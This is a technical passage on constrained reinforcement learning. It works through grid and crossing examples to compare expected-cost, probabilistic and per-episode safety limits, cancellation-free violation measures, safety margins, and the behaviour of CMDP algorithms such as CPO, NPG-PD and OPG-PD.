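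The mixture may also leave out a good deterministic policy. The third policy on the slippery grid is not the best response at any multiplier, so a learner that always finds the best response would never add it. To find it, the engineer would have to search beyond the mixture, for example by making small changes to the safe policy, much as AlSaqabi adjusted the sleep schedules of roadside radio units.

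Selecting a policy by its estimated cost also introduces a bias. Suppose 100 stored policies each have a true cost of 0.55, the limit is 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16 of the policies would appear to meet the limit, although none does. The engineer should therefore measure the chosen policy again, using data that was not used to select it.

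## What a randomised policy guarantees about safety

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed it in half of its episodes. An even mixture of the two routes on the grid does this when the limit is 0.5 risky steps. A designer therefore has to decide what the limit should guarantee.

Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode and $B$ the budget. There are four promises to choose from:

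- The average cost is within the budget: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$. This is what a CMDP requires.
- Every episode's cost is within the budget: $\Pr(C \le B) = 1$.
- An episode's cost is within the budget with high probability: $\Pr(C > B) \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$, such as 0.05.
- The limit holds during learning as well as afterwards.

A designer can also require any of the other guarantees to hold during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, studies problems in which the constraints must hold with probability one even during training.

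McMahan also distinguishes limits on the final total from "anytime" limits, which apply to the running total after every step. The two are the same if costs are never negative. They differ for a robot that can recharge, because its battery might run flat halfway through an episode that ends with a full charge.

### Four crossings

Suppose an episode offers four risky crossings, one after another. Each crossing earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the budget is 2. Three policies make different numbers of crossings per episode:

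| Policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start: all or none | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A coin toss at each crossing | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| Count the crossings and stop after two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three average two crossings, so they have the same expected reward and cost, and a learner that solves the CMDP could return any of them. The game between policy and multiplier tends to produce the all-or-none policy, because the best response is to make every crossing when the multiplier is below 1 and none when it is above 1.

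The policy that counts crossings needs memory only if the crossings look alike. If the agent can tell them apart, it can make the first two and skip the rest. Methods that add the remaining budget to the state can learn to stop before exceeding the budget, without randomness.

A policy can have the same average as the all-or-none policy and exceed the budget more often. An agent that makes three crossings in two thirds of its episodes and none in the rest also averages two, but it exceeds the budget two thirds of the time. This is the highest rate possible with an average of two, because every episode over budget contains at least three crossings.

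### Limits on the probability of overspending

A high-probability limit restricts how often the agent exceeds the budget, but not by how much, so it can allow policies that an average limit forbids. If at most 10% of episodes may exceed the budget, the best policy again has to randomise, making all four crossings in 10% of episodes and two in the others. It averages 2.2 crossings, which would break the average limit.

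A limit on average cost can nevertheless imply a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the average cost per episode may be at most 0.05. The agent can then enter an unsafe state in at most 5% of episodes, because each such episode has a cost of at least 1. But *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two limits are not equivalent. An agent that enters an unsafe state in only 2% of episodes, and stays there for 50 steps each time, meets the 5% limit but has an average cost of 1.

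Enlarging the state turns a high-probability limit on total cost into an ordinary CMDP constraint. McMahan adds the total cost so far to the state and introduces a new cost, which is 1 at the end of an episode if the total exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The average of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget, so limiting the average limits that probability. Value-based methods therefore face the same problem with ties as before.

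The larger state may also contain too many possible totals to list. McMahan notes that the constrained problem is NP-hard for every type of limit except a limit on the average, even if the policy may randomise. The approximation algorithm in the same paper avoids this difficulty by letting the policy slightly exceed both the budget and the permitted probability.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work directly with the probability that the agent stays within a set of safe states for the whole episode. They call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if this probability is at least $1-\delta$. They argue that limits on averages often don't suit safety-critical tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. They derive a formula for the gradient of this probability that resembles REINFORCE. Training makes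 the actions in a fully safe episode more probable, while an episode with any unsafe state adds nothing to the gradient.

If costs are never negative, limiting the average cost to zero also rules out costs in individual episodes, because the average can be zero only if episodes with a positive cost have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends this limit for severe harms, such as accidents involving autonomous cars, arguing that any positive limit permits some violations and sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) similarly concludes that a constraint on the average is not enough for safety in general, but can be if the limit is zero.

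A zero limit also suits value-based methods, because a deterministic policy is optimal if any policy can meet it.

### Harms that do not average out

Under an average limit, one episode with four crossings and one with none count the same as two episodes with two crossings each. This is reasonable if the harm is proportional to the number of crossings. If the harm equals the square of that number, the average harm per episode is 8 for the all-or-none policy, 5 for the policy that tosses a coin at each crossing and 4 for the policy that counts.

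Irreversible harm makes the difference larger, because the low-cost episodes that were supposed to balance the high-cost ones may never take place. Suppose a robot that exceeds the budget breaks permanently at the end of the episode. Its chance of surviving five episodes is about 3% with the all-or-none policy, 15% with a coin toss at each crossing, and 100% if it counts its crossings.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may cause irreversible harm. Giving one patient too little of a drug does not make up for giving another too much.

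Running many copies of an agent can make their average cost more predictable, but only if their random draws are independent. Suppose 1,000 robots use the all-or-none policy. If each tosses its own coin, they make 2,000 crossings in total on average, and 95% of the time the total is within about 125 of that. If a central server tosses one coin for all of them, the total is either 0 or 4,000. The expected cost per robot is 2 in both cases, so the CMDP constraint holds, but with the shared coin every robot exceeds the limit at once half the time.

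The same thing can happen without a central server if every robot starts its random number generator from the same seed. If the policy tosses a coin at each crossing, all 1,000 robots would exceed their budgets together with probability 5/16. An operator could avoid this by programming 500 robots to make every crossing and 500 to make none. The fleet would then make exactly 2,000 crossings, but half the robots would still exceed their individual budgets.

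### Violations that cancel out

A similar problem arises when researchers measure safety during learning. Let $V_c(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$, and $d$ the limit. The usual measure of total violation over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

Episodes below the limit make negative contributions, which can cancel the violations in other episodes. This is called error cancellation.

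On the grid with a limit of 0.5, suppose the learner alternates between the short and safe routes for 1,000 episodes. Its violation is $+0.5$ in half of them and $-0.5$ in the other half, so the total violation is zero. The total lost reward is also zero, because the short route takes one step fewer than the optimal average of 11 and the safe route takes one more. The learner therefore scores perfectly on both measures, although its policy has twice the permitted risk in every second episode.

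A stronger measure adds up only the positive parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

For the alternating learner, this is $500 \times 0.5 = 250$, and it keeps growing for as long as the learner alternates.

The weakness particularly affects Lagrangian methods, such as the game between policy and multiplier. In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta showed bounds without cancellation for methods that solve a linear programme in each episode. These programmes can take a lot of computation for large problems, and the paper left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve the same bounds.

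Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023 with their squared-penalty algorithm, which has a $\sqrt K$ bound on violation under the stronger measure. Ignoring constants and other factors, at most $\sqrt K/\epsilon$ episodes can violate the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. In a million episodes, at most 10,000, or 1%, could exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

The algorithm must be given the margin by which its initial safe policy stays within the limits. It first repeats this policy until its model of the environment is accurate enough to confirm that the policy is safe. With five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, the formula for the length of this phase gives around 300,000 episodes, even without constants and logarithms. Each later episode also takes more computation than an episode of a standard Lagrangian method.

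Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need for a known safe policy. They add an entropy term and a penalty on large multipliers, which damp the swings between policy and multiplier. Their bound on both lost reward and violation, again without cancellation, grows with $K^{0.93}$. This growth is slow enough to prove that the share of unsafe episodes eventually vanishes, but the bound is of little use for runs of realistic length. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 would take about $10^{43}$ episodes, even ignoring the other factors in the bound.

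Their simulations are more encouraging. On a small random problem in which reward and constraint conflicted, a standard algorithm kept breaking the limit at regular intervals, while the new one settled down. Changing the standard algorithm's learning rate changed how fast it oscillated but did not make the swings smaller. The standard algorithm looked better than the new one by the weaker measure. Müller, Alatur and colleagues chose the settings by experiment, because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the settings from the theorem.

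Other recent algorithms prevent cancellation by changing how they set the multiplier. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), the update adds up only positive estimated violations, so a cautious episode cannot offset a later violation. The strong measure of violation again grows roughly with $\sqrt K$.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, calculate the weight on cost from scratch in each round. They study contextual bandits, in which the agent observes a situation, takes one action and starts again. If the estimated cost is within the budget, the weight is zero. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the smallest weight that brings the cost down to the budget. If the cost jumps past the budget at some weight, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump in the proportions that meet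 the budget exactly. If the budget still can't be met, the algorithm uses a maximum weight.

On the grid with a limit of 0.25, such an agent would take the short route with probability 0.25 in every episode once its estimates were accurate, instead of taking it in every fourth episode. Pandit and colleagues tested the algorithm on choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and for a building. Its constraint violation was six to nine times lower than that of methods based on multipliers or virtual queues, and its regret was lower or comparable.

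Even this measure averages over situations within a round. A supervisor could choose risky controllers for heavy payloads and cautious ones for light payloads without recording a violation. Pandit and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that must meet the budget in every situation, and they prove the same rates for it.

### Staying within the limit in every episode

A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid violations altogether, because it may have to try an action to find out that it is unsafe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that may use unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation does not depend on the length of the run.

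If the learner already knows a safe policy, it can avoid even the early violations. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume that it knows a baseline policy and an upper bound $\beta$ on its expected cost, with $\beta$ below the limit $\alpha$. For any new policy, the learner calculates a cautious upper bound $w$ on the cost. If $w$ is above $\alpha$, it tosses a coin at the start of the episode and runs the baseline with probability

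$$\frac{w - \alpha}{w - \beta}$$

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost of the episode is then at most $\alpha$.

In the four-crossings problem, $\alpha$ is 2 and an untested policy might make all four crossings, so $w$ is 4. If the baseline averages 1.9 crossings, the learner runs it in 95% of episodes and tries the new policy in the other 5%. If the baseline never crosses, the learner can try the new policy in half of episodes.

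Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by looking for a better baseline. Let $m$ be the initial baseline's margin, $\alpha - \beta$, and $\rho$ the largest margin that any policy can achieve. The algorithm finds a baseline with a margin of at least $\rho/2$ while staying within the limit, then uses it for the rest of the run. Over $T$ episodes, its regret grows at most with

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho} + \frac{1}{m\rho}$$

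apart from logarithms and the size of the problem. With $m = 0.1$, $\rho = 2$ and a million episodes, this expression is about 505. For an algorithm that keeps the original baseline, the corresponding expression, $\sqrt T/m$, is 10,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm that keeps to the limit in every episode can have a better general dependence on $T$, $m$ and $\rho$.

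The guarantee holds with high probability for all episodes together, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. But the "hard constraints" in the title still limit expected cost. When the coin selects the untested policy, the agent may make four crossings, twice the budget, and the constraint holds only because the expectation includes the coin toss.

The strong measure of violation depends on what counts as the policy, even when the agent's behaviour is identical. If the policy is "toss a coin, then make all the crossings or none", its expected cost is 2 in every episode and its violation is zero. If the policy is whatever the coin selects, the violation is 2 in half of the episodes. An engineer who reads that an algorithm has zero violation should therefore check whether the proof averages over a draw at the start of the episode.

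### Safety margins

Learned costs contain errors, so a policy that appears to meet the limit exactly may be slightly over it. Designers usually add a safety margin by tightening the limit from $d$ to $d - \epsilon$ during training, where $\epsilon$ is large enough to cover the error.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at each of the four crossings, and an engineer measures its average cost over 400 episodes. The cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 1, so the measured average has a standard error of 0.05. A margin of 0.1 equals two standard errors. Halving the margin at the same confidence level takes four times as many episodes.

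The margin reduces reward. On the grid with a limit of 0.5, a margin of 0.05 makes the agent take the short route in 45% of episodes instead of 50%, which raises its average from 11 steps to 11.1. This loss of 0.1 is the margin multiplied by $\lambda^* = 2$. More generally, if some policy stays below the limit by $\xi$, the agent can create a margin of $\epsilon$ by following that policy in a fraction $\epsilon/\xi$ of its episodes and the optimal policy in the rest. The loss is at most that fraction of the difference in reward between the two policies, so a margin can reduce reward substantially when even the safest policy is close to the limit.

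*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* bounds the number of training episodes its algorithm needs. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$, this number grows with $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the algorithm tightens the limit and the number grows with $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$, where $\xi$ now belongs to the safest policy. For 20 steps and $\xi = 1$, the second bound is 400 times the first.

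During learning, the margin also has to be large enough when the errors occur. Suppose the cost error is 0.3 in each of the first 100 episodes and zero afterwards, and the designer uses a constant margin of 0.03 for 1,000 episodes. The errors and the margins each add up to 30, so there is no violation by the usual measure. But each of the first 100 episodes is over the limit by 0.27.

Zuo, Wang and He's algorithm, FlexDOME, therefore starts with a large margin and shrinks it no faster than the error shrinks. The total violation without cancellation then stays almost constant, however long the run. The drawback is that regret grows with $T^{5/6}$. The margin in episode $t$ is proportional to $t^{-1/6}$, so it takes a million times as many episodes to become ten times smaller.

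An "almost constant" violation can still be large. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial period, whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. With five steps and all other factors set to 1, that period lasts about two million episodes. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too cautious and multiplied it by $10^{-5}$ in their experiments. With the smaller margin, the algorithm still kept violations near zero on small random problems, and in the standard setting it lost slightly more reward than the best earlier method.

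The guarantees for violation during learning compare as follows, leaving out all factors except the number of episodes $K$:

| Method | Regret | Violation without cancellation | Starts from a known safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | yes |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | no |
| FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | almost constant | no |
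| MA-OPS | $\sqrt K$ | zero | yes |

Of the four, only MA-OPS uses a regret in which good and bad episodes can cancel out. All four measure violation by a policy's expected cost.

Keeping the average below the budget doesn't guarantee that every episode stays within it either. With an average of 1.9 crossings instead of 2, the all-or-none policy still exceeds the budget in 47.5% of episodes. The policy with a coin toss at each crossing exceeds it in 28%, down from 31%.

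In long episodes, leaving a margin below the budget works much better with per-step randomisation than with an all-or-none policy. With 400 possible crossings and a budget of 200, lowering the chance of each crossing from 50% to 45% means the agent exceeds the budget in only about 2% of episodes. An all-or-none policy with the same average would still exceed it in 45%.

### When an average is the right limit

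Many real budgets are averages, such as Alipay's coupon budget and the cap on late answers from Kuwait City's roadside radio units. Over 10,000 independent episodes, even the all-or-none policy almost always averages between 1.95 and 2.05 crossings per episode. If only the total matters, a stricter limit on each episode would leave part of the budget unused.

An average limit also lets the agent take risks where they are most useful. Suppose each crossing is worth 10 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half. With a limit of two crossings in every episode, the agent earns an average of 11. With an average limit of two, it can make all four crossings in the episodes where each is worth 10 and none in the others, earning an average of 20.

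Stricter guarantees may also be impossible to meet. If the floor is slippery and the robot has at least a 1% chance of sliding into a hazard whatever it does, no policy can avoid the hazard with a probability above 99%. No policy could then meet the limit of zero that *SB-TRPO* recommends, and the designer would have to choose an acceptable level of risk, even if the choice is partly arbitrary.

A designer can also combine an average limit with a limit on each episode. In the example with two kinds of episode, suppose the agent may average two crossings but never make more than three. It then makes three when they are valuable and one when they are not, which earns 15.5 on average.

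## Whether randomisation explains the preference for policy-gradient methods

Cai and colleagues claimed in 2021 that researchers rarely use value-based methods under constraints because these methods search only deterministic policies. Software libraries and benchmarks offer a rough check on whether researchers rarely use them.

### Counting the algorithms

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, present a software library for constrained reinforcement learning with 33 algorithms:

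| Group | Algorithms | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 13 | a trained stochastic policy |
| Off-policy | 3 | a trained actor, which is deterministic in two cases |
| Altered problems, such as Sauté RL | 6 | a trained stochastic policy |
| Model-based | 7 | a trained policy, or planning with a learned model |
| Offline, "Q-learning based" | 3 | varies |
| Offline, other | 1 | a trained policy |

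On-policy methods learn only from steps the current policy has taken, while off-policy methods also reuse older steps. Most of the on-policy algorithms build on PPO or TRPO, two policy-gradient methods that limit how much each update can change the policy.

The library does not include DQN. The three algorithms in its "Q-learning based" group all learn from a fixed log, and the label fits them only loosely. VAE-BC imitates the logged actions without learning any values. C-CRR trains an actor to imitate the logged actions that a critic rates highly. Only BCQ-Lag takes the action with the highest learned value, and it chooses from a set that another network proposes.

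Other benchmarks show the same pattern. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 13 algorithms, three of which ignore costs. All 13 are policy-gradient methods. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven constrained methods, all on-policy and mostly based on PPO. A version of PPO also performed best in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on the video game Doom.

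The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 23 representative algorithms for problems that limit expected cost. One is Le and colleagues' game-based algorithm, which trains its policies by fitted Q iteration, but the only code the survey lists for it is the authors' own. For constrained policy optimization (CPO), a policy-gradient method, the survey lists the authors' code and four shared libraries. A researcher who wants a baseline will therefore find CPO much easier to use.

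These counts cover only methods that developers include in software libraries. They largely miss theoretical work on small finite problems, where value-based methods are more common. The first claim therefore holds best for deep reinforcement learning.

The counts also depend on where one draws the line between the families, because actor-critic methods learn values too. De Cooman and Suykens derive both kinds of method from the same framework. With a penalised reward $\tilde r = r - \lambda c$, the learning targets are

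$$y_{\text{value-based}} = \tilde r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b), \qquad y_{\text{actor-critic}} = \tilde r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b|s')\,Q(s',b)$$

The actor-critic target averages over the actor's probabilities instead of taking the maximum. Training then moves the actor towards actions with higher values. Most methods in the OmniSafe library learn values and would count as value-based under a broad definition, but none chooses actions using those values alone.

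### Researchers who cite randomisation

Some researchers do give randomisation as their reason. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes that Q-learning and classical dynamic programming "cannot be used to solve CMDPs as they yield deterministic policies". But Krishnamurthy adds in the next sentence that one can construct Lagrangian versions of Q-learning, citing 2007 work with Djonin, so the objection is to ordinary Q-learning.

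Nearly the same sentence appears in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, so the two are not independent evidence. The clearest case is *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011), which uses policy gradients because the optimal policy is randomised. De Cooman and Suykens recommend actor-critic methods for the same reason.

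Randomisation has therefore influenced some researchers' choices. But a few papers don't show why the field as a whole prefers policy-gradient methods, and the algorithms in the libraries suggest other reasons.

### Continuous actions

The most popular test problems involve robots whose actions are continuous. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts two early benchmarks. The agent in AI Safety Gridworlds chooses among four moves, which would suit DQN, while the robot in Safety Gym has continuous actions. Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym, and CRAX takes several of its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

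DQN outputs one value per action, so using it to control a robot would require dividing each motor's range into levels. A robot with eight motors and 11 levels per motor has $11^8$, or about 214 million, possible actions. A policy network for the same robot needs to output only a mean and a spread for each motor.

If this explanation is right, policy-gradient methods should dominate these tasks even without constraints, and OmniSafe shows this pattern. Ji and colleagues checked OmniSafe's code by comparing its versions of seven standard unconstrained algorithms with other implementations. All seven train a policy, and none is DQN. An unconstrained problem never requires randomisation, so randomisation cannot explain why DQN is missing there.

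Two other groups of algorithms in the library are also evidence against this explanation. DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag add a multiplier to methods with deterministic actors. If developers had avoided Q-learning because it cannot randomise, they would have had the same reason to avoid these two. Sauté RL puts a limit on every episode, and a deterministic policy can be enough for such a limit, yet the library offers it only with PPO and TRPO.

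The stochastic policies used in robot tasks are also poorly suited to the kind of randomisation that a CMDP can require. They usually draw each motor command from a bell curve around a single mean, and this randomness mainly helps the agent explore. Such a policy cannot steer hard left half the time and hard right the other half without often steering somewhere in between. It can split its episodes between two routes only if small differences in steering happen to lead to different routes.

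Continuous actions matter outside robotics too. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) introduces nine planning problems from industry. In one, the agent decides which power stations to switch on and how much electricity each should produce. An action in these problems consists of 32 numbers on average and up to 272. Even if each of 32 numbers could take only two values, DQN would have to compare about four billion actions. Ramanujam and colleagues tested on-policy algorithms from OmniSafe, so the library's selection of algorithms carried over to industrial planning.

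### Existing code and fast simulators

An engineer can turn PPO or Q-learning into a constrained method equally easily, by adding a multiplier that penalises cost and a rule for updating it. A DQN agent can store reward and cost separately in its replay buffer and recalculate the penalised reward whenever the multiplier changes. The ease of adding a multiplier therefore explains why Lagrangian methods are popular, but not why they so often use policy gradients.

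Existing code explains the preference for policy-gradient methods better than randomisation does. The library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium starts from a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and each new algorithm inherits most of its code from that one. To add PPO, Ji and colleagues only had to introduce one setting and rewrite the function that calculates the policy's loss. A value-based method would share less of this code.

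Fast simulators also reduce the advantage of learning from old data. Tomilin and colleagues simulated about a million steps per second on two of their tasks, so 500 million steps would take less than ten minutes. They say that on-policy methods suit their compiled training loop. Two off-policy actor-critic methods performed as well as their on-policy counterparts but ran at about a third of the speed. Reusing old steps saves little when new ones can be simulated this quickly, but it could save a great deal on a physical robot.

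### Fine-tuning language models

Policy gradients are also common in fine-tuning language models, where actions are discrete. Wachi and colleagues describe this as an emerging use of constrained reinforcement learning, and give the example of Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then uses PPO with a multiplier to make the language model more helpful while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

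In language model fine-tuning, each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Taking a maximum over the vocabulary is easy, so continuous actions do not explain the use of PPO. Randomisation does not explain it either, because developers already used PPO to fine-tune language models from human feedback without a separate limit on harm.

A simpler reason is that a language model already outputs a probability for every token, so it is a stochastic policy before fine-tuning begins and PPO can adjust it directly. Q-learning would first have to estimate the value of each token. Safe RLHF appeared two years after Cai and colleagues made their claim, so it may have reinforced the preference for policy gradients but cannot have caused it.

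Continuous actions and existing code therefore explain more of the pattern in deep reinforcement learning than randomisation does. Randomisation is a more convincing reason in finite problems, where taking a maximum is easy. A direct test would compare a mixture of DQN policies with a constrained policy-gradient method on tasks with discrete actions. Sengupta and colleagues' warehouse task would have suited this test, but they did not run it.

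### What an actor adds

An actor does not solve the problem of ties by itself. Suppose the agent on the grid takes the short route with probability $w$, which a softmax computes from one adjustable score. At a fixed multiplier, the gradient of the combined objective with respect to that score is

$$w(1-w)(2-\lambda)$$

Training pushes $w$ towards 1 if $\lambda$ is below 2 and towards 0 if $\lambda$ is above 2. At exactly 2 the gradient is zero for every $w$, so an agent that starts at 50% stays there whether the limit on risky steps is 0.25 or 0.9. The exact policy gradient at the best multiplier therefore contains no more information about the right probability than the Q-values do.

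The advantage of an actor is that it stores $w$ and keeps it when the multiplier changes. Training can then move $w$ gradually and stop between the extremes, provided that the changes in the multiplier lead $w$ to the right value.

### The zero duality gap

In 2019, Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within the limits. The best multiplier then always gives the right optimal value, as it does on the grid. This result is useful because expected reward is generally not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids one because randomised policies can achieve every weighted average of the totals that other policies achieve.

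A gap can appear if the agent is restricted to deterministic policies. On the grid with a limit of 0.5, the best multiplier still gives a value of 11 steps, but the best deterministic policy within the limit takes 12, so the gap is one step. A neural network that cannot represent the right probabilities can also leave a gap. Ding and colleagues include this gap in their method's approximation error.

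A zero gap does not break the tie between policies at the best multiplier or guarantee that a gradient method will find the right one. According to *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, simple gradient descent may miss the global optimum. Even when there are no poor local optima, an algorithm can circle the solution without reaching it.

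### Three constrained policy-gradient algorithms

Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) trains an actor and a critic on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ and updates the multiplier by the same rule as in the repeated game between policy and multiplier. The critic learns fastest, then the actor, then the multiplier. RCPO's policy can represent a 25% chance of taking the short route, but training may still jump between nearly deterministic policies because the actor learns faster than the multiplier.

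Primal-dual natural policy gradient (NPG-PD) updates the policy and the multiplier together. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each state and action, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)\, e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}$$

where $Q_t$ is the action value for $r - \lambda_t c$ under the current policy. Actions with higher values become more probable, but no action's probability falls to zero in a single update. The multiplier follows the same rule as in RCPO.

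On the grid with a limit of 0.25, let both step sizes be 0.1 and start at $w = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$. The agent is taking too much risk, so $\lambda$ rises and $w$ falls. When $w$ reaches 0.25, $\lambda$ is about 2.5, so $w$ keeps falling to about 0.07. Then $\lambda$ drops, and $w$ climbs back to about 0.53. Each cycle takes roughly 150 updates, and the swings slowly widen. The guarantee for NPG-PD covers the average over all updates, so it does not rule out a last policy that takes twice the permitted risk.

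CPO does not wait for a multiplier to adjust. In each update, it approximates the effect of a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ and solves

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\theta_k) - d + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of expected reward and cost. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the action probabilities, and $\delta$ limits the size of the update.

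Suppose the agent on the grid starts with a 10% chance of taking the short route, the limit is 0.25 and $\delta$ is 0.01. With exact gradients, successive updates change the probability to 15.1%, 20.9%, 25.3% and 25.0%. CPO finds the right probability because it uses the cost and its gradient separately from the reward. It overshoots slightly because it treats a curved function as a straight line. Without the limit on the size of the update, the first step would have raised the probability to 37%.

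In larger problems, the errors in this approximation can matter more. Ji and colleagues note that CPO's approximations occasionally lead to bad updates. They report average costs above the limit on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium for CPO, 13 for RCPO and 6 for PPO with a multiplier. All three methods train stochastic policies, so the ability to randomise was not enough to keep them within the limit. On the six tasks with a speed limit, CPO and RCPO met the limit on all six and PPO with a multiplier met it on five. These tasks have less randomness, which may make their costs easier to control.

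Settings unrelated to constraints can greatly affect reward. In one task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on PPO's updates from 0.3 to 0.1, and the reward of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Settings specific to the constraint had much less effect on reward in their experiments.

### Making the last policy converge

Ding and colleagues give two methods that stop the policy and multiplier from oscillating. Each method updates them together, with the same constant step size, so the designer does not have to tune separate step sizes.

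The first, RPG-PD, adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on large multipliers, both with strength $\tau$. Apart from a small minimum probability for each action, the updates are

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t + \eta(V_c(\pi_t) - d)\big)$$

where $Q_t$ now includes the bonus for future randomness. The bonus pulls the action probabilities towards each other, and the penalty pulls the multiplier towards zero, so each swing is smaller than the last.

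The drawback is that the algorithm settles on a policy that slightly exceeds the limit. When $\lambda$ stops changing, the second update gives $V_c(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda$, which is the size of the excess. On the grid with a limit of 0.25 and $\tau = 0.02$, the multiplier settles near 2 and the agent takes the short route 29% of the time. Training with a limit of 0.21 instead brings the rate back to 25%. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the error but also damps the swings more slowly.

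RPG-PD's last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of both the optimal reward and the limit after roughly $\epsilon^{-6}$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about 64 times as many updates. The number of updates barely depends on the number of states, but the theorem assumes that the agent knows the exact values of its current policy.

The second method, OPG-PD, removes this bias by updating the policy and the multiplier based on a prediction of each other's next value. It keeps a main copy of both. In each round, it uses the previous gradient to predict their next values, measures the gradient at the predicted point, and applies that gradient to the main copy. On the grid with a step size of 0.1, the distance to the solution halves about every 280 updates once the swings are small enough to keep the probability away from 0 and 1.

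OPG-PD reaches an error of $\epsilon$ after a number of updates proportional to $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$. By this formula, reaching an error of 0.01 takes four times as many updates as reaching 0.1, compared with a million times as many for RPG-PD. But the constant factor can be very large. For four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem requires a step size below about 0.00006, while Ding and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiment. The theorem also assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that the agent can start in any state.

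The experiment compared four methods with the same step size. NPG-PD kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD's oscillations died down, and it met the constraint with slightly less reward than OPG-PD. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and earned the most reward.

The fourth method set the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current violation, the accumulated violation and how fast the violation is changing. The method also avoided oscillation, but its reward was far from optimal.

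Results for PID control are mixed on larger benchmarks. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that PID control made PPO less likely to become strongly unsafe during training, with a similar reward. In CRAX, PPO with an ordinary multiplier met the limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 19 for the PID version. But the ordinary version was often too cautious, and it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24.
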